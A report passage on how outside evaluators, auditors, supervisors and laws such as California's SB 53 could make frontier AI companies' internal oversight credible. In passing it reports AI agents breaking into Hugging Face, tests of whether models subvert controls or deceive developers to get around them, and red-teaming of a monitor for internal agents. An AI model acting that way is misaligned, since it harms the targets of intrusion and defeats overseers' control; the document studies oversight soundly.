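| Outside committee members | Local people bear some of the risk and can see the documents | No, because the risk isn't local and the documents are secret | Members from groups at risk, independent appointment and full access | Transfers with changes |
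| Containment | The agent doesn't look for weaknesses | No | Several layers, monitoring, and new tests for each generation of models | Transfers with changes |
| Incident and near-miss reporting | Clear definitions and a recipient who doesn't punish honest mistakes | The records are better, but the definitions and recipients are weaker | A list of reportable events and a neutral recipient | Transfers with changes |
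| Loss of funding | The institution depends on a funder that doesn't profit from the work | No | Investors and insurers are only weak substitutes | Does not transfer |
| Loss of licence | Officials can suspend one laboratory without crippling the field | Not with so few leading companies | A licensing law and smaller penalties for particular work | Transfers with changes |

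## Can evaluators, auditors and laws make internal oversight credible?

No government licenses frontier AI developers, so outsiders who want to check a company's safety claims usually need its permission. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees.

Until then, outside testers had mostly received finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, and its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. The paper adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Testers who see only the finished model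 can't check those procedures.

### Seven questions about access

The first attempts were small. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, staff from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

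Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, use these pilots to set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle. They also recommend answers:

- **What can evaluators examine?** At a minimum, the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the models' alignment.
- **How do they get information?** From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as employees who do similar work. A company that refuses a request should explain why.
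- **How long do they stay?** Continuously, because the systems keep changing.
- **When do they investigate?** All the time, with extra investigations after a serious incident or a major change.
- **What terms apply?** Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection, agreed in advance.
- **What can they publish?** A detailed report at least every three months. The company may remove sensitive information but not criticism, and the evaluators should disclose whether the missing parts affect their conclusions.
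- **Where do they take a serious concern?** To a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government if nobody else deals with it.

Under these terms, an evaluator could embarrass a company but not stop it. The company would have to publish a response listing the recommendations it intended to adopt, but it could reject the rest.

### The terms that the companies accepted

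In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

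A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangements much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce agrees in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes "scoped rules of access".

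| Evaluator | People and time | Subject | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic's risks and safety practices | Anthropic can remove sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone could tell | OpenAI can request removals; Apollo can't publish what employees tell it without OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
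| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request removals; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The restriction on internal models is serious. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was never meant for release, so Transluce couldn't publish its results on a similar model. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can halt a release, so this private report could matter more than the public one.

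METR's assignment at OpenAI is more ambitious. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and will choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is harder to count as oversight, because Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares this to contract work. He is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI may still expand the programme, and has agreed with Transluce that they intend to follow up with broader access in early 2027.

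Evaluators also differ in how they are paid. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace, and must approve the staff Transluce sends. METR has generally relied on donations and declined payment for its evaluations, though companies have given it free access to models. Anthropic also has a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding this work. Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would have a commercial reason to avoid concluding that the leading models were too dangerous to use.

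Evaluators' right to publish has improved quickly. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of the post. By November, Transluce had editorial control of its report, subject to the restrictions above. None of the published terms gives an evaluator the power to stop a training run or a release.

### What access can reveal

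METR has caught some things that a reader of Anthropic's public documents could not. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) noticed that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but relied partly on evidence from outside the report because it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

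The August report contained a more important discrepancy. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", a threshold that matters because doubling the pace of progress is one of the conditions in its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version described an overall speedup of more than a factor of two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close and uncertain the estimate was, and outsiders would not have known this without METR.

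Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

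The objection about social ties is a good reason to disclose those ties and use several evaluators, but it is less convincing as a description of METR's conduct, since METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public. The objection about authority is much stronger, because a company that can end an arrangement at any time can make an evaluator hesitate without threatening to end it.

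### From evaluators to auditors

An embedded evaluator at an AI company has a much less settled job than a financial auditor, who compares a company's accounts with a standard. Cotra worries that the industry is talking about "verifying" and "auditing" too early, because companies don't make standardised claims about the risk of losing control that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes some of the missing structure. Auditors would check a company's claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal use of models, security and decision-making. It would also cover more kinds of harm than the current embedded pilots do, including social harms such as addiction to AI.

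Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more private information and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company was deceiving them about anything important.

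They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic is probably moving toward the second level, while a six-week study of one company's alignment tests is too narrow to reach it. The grades would help readers, who might otherwise assume "independently assessed" always means the same thing.

A conclusion would also expire once the facts behind it changed. Suppose an auditor approved the sandbox for Larch, the imaginary model used earlier, and the company gave Larch new network permissions a week later. The company could no longer cite the approval, even if the auditor's next visit was months away.

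Auditors have their own conflicts of interest. Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit work and the industry. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after Enron. These protections are sensible, but a legal duty to hire an auditor won't achieve much until they exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an OpenAI policy proposal, calling it a list of obligations with "unstated prerequisites".

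### Who can say no?

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that better information isn't enough. They describe the current system as one in which companies build and make the decisions, while evaluators can inspect and warn. The first of the three measures they propose is a named owner for every consequential decision.

Before acting, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. Later it would add what happened. The public would get a summary with the owner's name, but only an outside supervisor would learn who had objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date.

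A record like this would have shown why OpenAI's responders let the hacking test continue in June 2026. Naming people could also make them defensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, so they would judge a decision by what its owner knew and did at the time, even if it turned out badly.

The second measure is a supervisor with the power to halt work. Each company would host an independent team, and all the companies would pay into a common fund, so that none of them paid its own supervisors directly. A concern would go to a named senior person, then the board, then an independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone who didn't report to the chief executive could block a short, published list of actions:

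- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

A contract could create this power without a new law. The power would be far stronger than the right to publish, but the company would have to sign the contract and might later refuse to renew it. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would need legislation to last.

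Their third measure is for companies to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined beforehand. The worry is "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next model before anyone has dealt with the problems found in the last one. There is no particular ratio of build time to review time at which development becomes unsafe.

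Suppose a company finishes a model every 110 days and one outside team needs 150 days to review each one. The first review ends 40 days after the second model is ready. The team finishes reviewing the fifth model 310 days after that model was ready, when two newer ones already exist. The company could hire a second team, but only if there were enough qualified people. It could also ask for a shallower review, which would shorten the published review time but make the oversight worse. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game both numbers, so they want the supervisor to keep the records.

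They ask companies to take only the publication steps immediately. Any company could publish who can stop a training run, who can overrule that person, and how long its last review took. This would reveal little about how to build a model, so fear of helping competitors is a weak reason to refuse.

### Do bank supervisors offer a good model?

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. The comparison is reasonable on access, since supervisors often work inside large banks and can read private records. But as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, a bank can't stop its supervisor's pay. The supervisor can also move from a question to a warning to an order, and can block dividends or make the bank raise more capital.

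Even these powers didn't save Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 the Swiss regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank, recorded 382 points that needed action, and classed 113 of them as high or critical risks. Depositors lost confidence anyway, and over a single weekend in March 2023 the government arranged for the rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse.

FINMA had access and independence, and it had used many of its powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues emphasise that it never used the strongest one, withdrawing the bank's licence. It had good reason to hesitate, because doing this to such a large bank could have started the panic that FINMA wanted to prevent. Afterwards it asked for more powers short of withdrawing a licence, including the power to fine banks. This supports the proposal for a short list of specific stops at AI companies, because a supervisor would probably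 find it easier to hold up one training run than to close a company.

Banks also have a measure that AI developers lack, the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. A supervisor can set a minimum ratio and act when a bank falls below it. Even so, Credit Suisse was well above its minimum at the end of 2022, less than three months before it failed. AI supervisors would have much poorer measures of danger, so it would be unwise to assume that they would know when to intervene.

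Working among the people you supervise can make it harder to challenge them. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors had become too deferential to the banks. An AI evaluator who hopes to work for a developer one day could become deferential too. Rotating evaluators and requiring a waiting period before they join a developer would help, though both would be difficult in a field with so few experts.

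### What the law adds

California was the first American state to regulate frontier developers' internal oversight directly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It puts most of its duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. They must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish any significant change with reasons within 30 days
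- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators took part
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury
- send the same office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months
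- give relevant staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and update the board on those reports.

The most important change may be that, under SB 53, a developer can now break the law by ignoring its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law in this way when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity but hadn't applied the misalignment safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Because companies write their own frameworks, SB 53 gives those that word them loosely an advantage over those that make clear promises.

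The duty to report incidents has gaps too. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun to cause harm. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so whether the company had to report the break-in probably depended on how officials interpreted that category.

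SB 53's whistleblower protection is also fairly narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, and it protects them when they go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people inside the company, but doesn't list outside evaluators. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed in a dispute over his contact with METR, couldn't safely assume that the law protected those conversations.

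*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends the law's basic approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so California trusts them to design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. The report urges the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The contributors' later jobs show how small this field is. One has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI, and a third to the office that receives California's incident reports.

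New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluations of models, and require companies to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The EU's code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, generally requires independent outside evaluators for the riskiest models.

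| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
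| Power to withdraw a model | No | No | Yes, from the European market |

For the smallest company subject to all of California's duties, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more. The European penalties are much larger, but the Commission has been able to impose them for only four months and has had little time to build a record of enforcement. It can withdraw a model only from the European market, so that power wouldn't stop a training run in California.

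Rules like these could burden small companies more than large ones, which can afford lawyers and testers. The $500 million threshold is meant to prevent this, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether it frees them from the extra work. For instance, a large customer might demand the same paperwork from a small supplier. The possible burden on small companies is a reason to watch how the rules work in practice, but a weak reason to exempt the few companies with the most capable models.

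Anthropic wants a federal law that goes beyond California's by requiring regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that this law replace state rules on the same safety functions, while leaving subjects such as child safety to the states. A single national standard would be simpler for companies, but a weak one could remove existing protections.

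### When one company slows down alone

A company that slows its own work can't make its competitors slow down too. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that in eleven months Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion, many with commitments that run for years. A long pause would leave a company paying for chips while its customers moved elsewhere. So far, companies have slowed only part of their work. When OpenAI held back its largest training run, for example, it stressed that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

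Evaluators can solve one version of this problem. Suppose each of two companies values the outcome at 3 if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. If racing alone is worth 2, each prefers to slow down as long as it can trust the other to do the same, and an evaluator who confirms that both are complying may be enough. If racing alone is worth 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does. An evaluator would then only be able to report the cheating, so the agreement would need a penalty greater than 1 to hold.

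Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and it may differ between companies. Amodei's September essay proposed three steps that would help in either case: embedded evaluators at every leading company, joint action by democratic governments and industry to control the pace of development, and coordination with China while keeping export controls on chips. His November sequel outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also pace frontier development, including through speed limits to prevent AI from taking over the whole process of improving AI.

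Amodei hopes companies will copy one another's good practices, because researchers prefer to work for careful employers. Altman's pledge, which followed Anthropic's, is some evidence for this. But OpenAI then offered less access than Altman had promised, so competition for talent may be more effective at getting companies to make pledges than at getting them to keep them.

OpenAI has proposed that developers be required to pass shared safety checks before building more capable models, which would also bind its competitors if they all joined. The proposal needs a common way to tell when a company has reached a threshold, and OpenAI has suggested using perplexity along with other tests. The company has also released data on the perplexity of its models over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign". In September, a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026) urged companies to negotiate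 a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could violate competition law, so they may need a government's permission.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to start a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They could write standards that suit them and burden newcomers. The nuclear industry offers a more encouraging precedent. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and its inspectors' ratings affect what plants pay for insurance. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could always shut down a plant that ignored the institute, and no American agency has that power over an AI developer.

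Over 1,100 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei, have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists the main criticisms, including that established companies want to shape regulation for their own benefit, that the signatories are naive about China, and that they are asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last criticism doesn't account for the difference between slowing down alone and slowing down together, but it is fair for easy measures that need no agreement, such as publishing who can halt a run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation before an international agreement.

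Secrecy makes wider cooperation harder. Evaluators who see several companies' training methods are attractive targets for spies. In 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. They later tried to reach METR's internal data through a part of its systems it had mistakenly exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by reading secrets only on the developer's premises, which is one reason Charnock and colleagues favour embedding them there.

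A domestic system would still leave out developers in other countries. It would also struggle with models whose parameters anyone can download, because a supervisor inside the developer can't oversee other people who modify the model. China could gain from an American slowdown, but it also has reason to fear an accident with a very capable model, wherever it happens. The White House has agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. This is far less than a shared limit on the pace of AI development, but each government can benefit from a warning without trusting the other to slow down.
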